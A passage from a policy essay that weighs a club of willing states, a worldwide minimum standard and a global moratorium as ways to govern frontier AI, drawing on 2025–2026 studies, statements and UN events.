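A minimum that covers testing, incident reports and security would depend less on finding hidden chips, because it would mainly apply to companies that operate openly and want customers. Auditors could check most of it through documents, site visits and protected whistleblowers. They would struggle most with a secret state project, which a minimum for civil developers would not cover.

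### A club, a worldwide minimum or a halt

Some governments would start with a club of willing states and admit others later. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that middle powers such as Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the Netherlands and France have led AI initiatives that start in restricted groups and stay open to other states. The September 2026 Call follows this pattern, since the President of Finland still invites other leaders to endorse it. Trager and colleagues argue that a small agreement that is ready to go ahead also gives its members an alternative if talks among all countries stall, which may make a wide agreement easier to reach.

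The states most willing to adopt strict rules are not the ones with the most developers, so a club without the United States and China would set a high standard for a small part of the industry. Its best way to influence developers elsewhere is to bar those that fail its standard from its market, as the EU bars unsafe airlines from its airspace. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, argues that every country should shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). A country can do that without a treaty, but the club could change what foreign developers do only if its market were big enough that they wanted to keep it.

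Supporters of a worldwide minimum answer that a club leaves out most of the world. According to the World Internet Conference, 118 UN members have taken part in none of seven major AI initiatives. Those countries will use the models and suffer the accidents, and a developer could move to any of them.

Initiatives with broad membership usually have weak content. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body that China proposed, scores AI initiatives for breadth of membership, from 0 to 1, and for formality, from 0 to 5. China's Global AI Governance Initiative scores 1 for breadth and 1 for formality, while the EU's AI Act scores 0.33 and 5. But a small membership does not guarantee firm rules. The BRICS statement on AI is almost as narrow in membership as the EU's law and as informal as China's initiative.

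A worldwide minimum seems most useful for rules that impose little burden and become less effective with each country that stays out, especially rules on incident warnings. Even AI companies support some of this. Aguirre reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the executives who asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

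Others think any gradual approach is too slow. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for an immediate halt to frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They want development, financing and sales to stop until five conditions are met, including independent certification before release, disclosure of incidents and failed tests, and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

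The three-round example gives this view some support. If danger grows by two levels a round and tolerance by one, a floor that keeps its members falls further behind the danger each round. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes a later halt harder, because chips spread and algorithms improve. They also say that developers must stop before they train a dangerous model.

The main argument against a halt is that it needs the least willing states to join first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Aguirre reports that President Trump, speaking at the UN in September 2026, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A halt also depends on the checks that work least well. A state that hid a few thousand chips would gain far more by cheating on a halt than on a testing rule, because its rivals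 would have stopped.

A strict minimum would contain the same certification, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms that the civil society groups set as conditions for restarting development after a halt. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a minimum disagree mostly about whether companies may continue development while governments write the rules. A club could draft the restart conditions now and apply them in its own markets. If a disaster then persuaded Washington and Beijing to halt development, they would have a tested text for deciding when to restart it.
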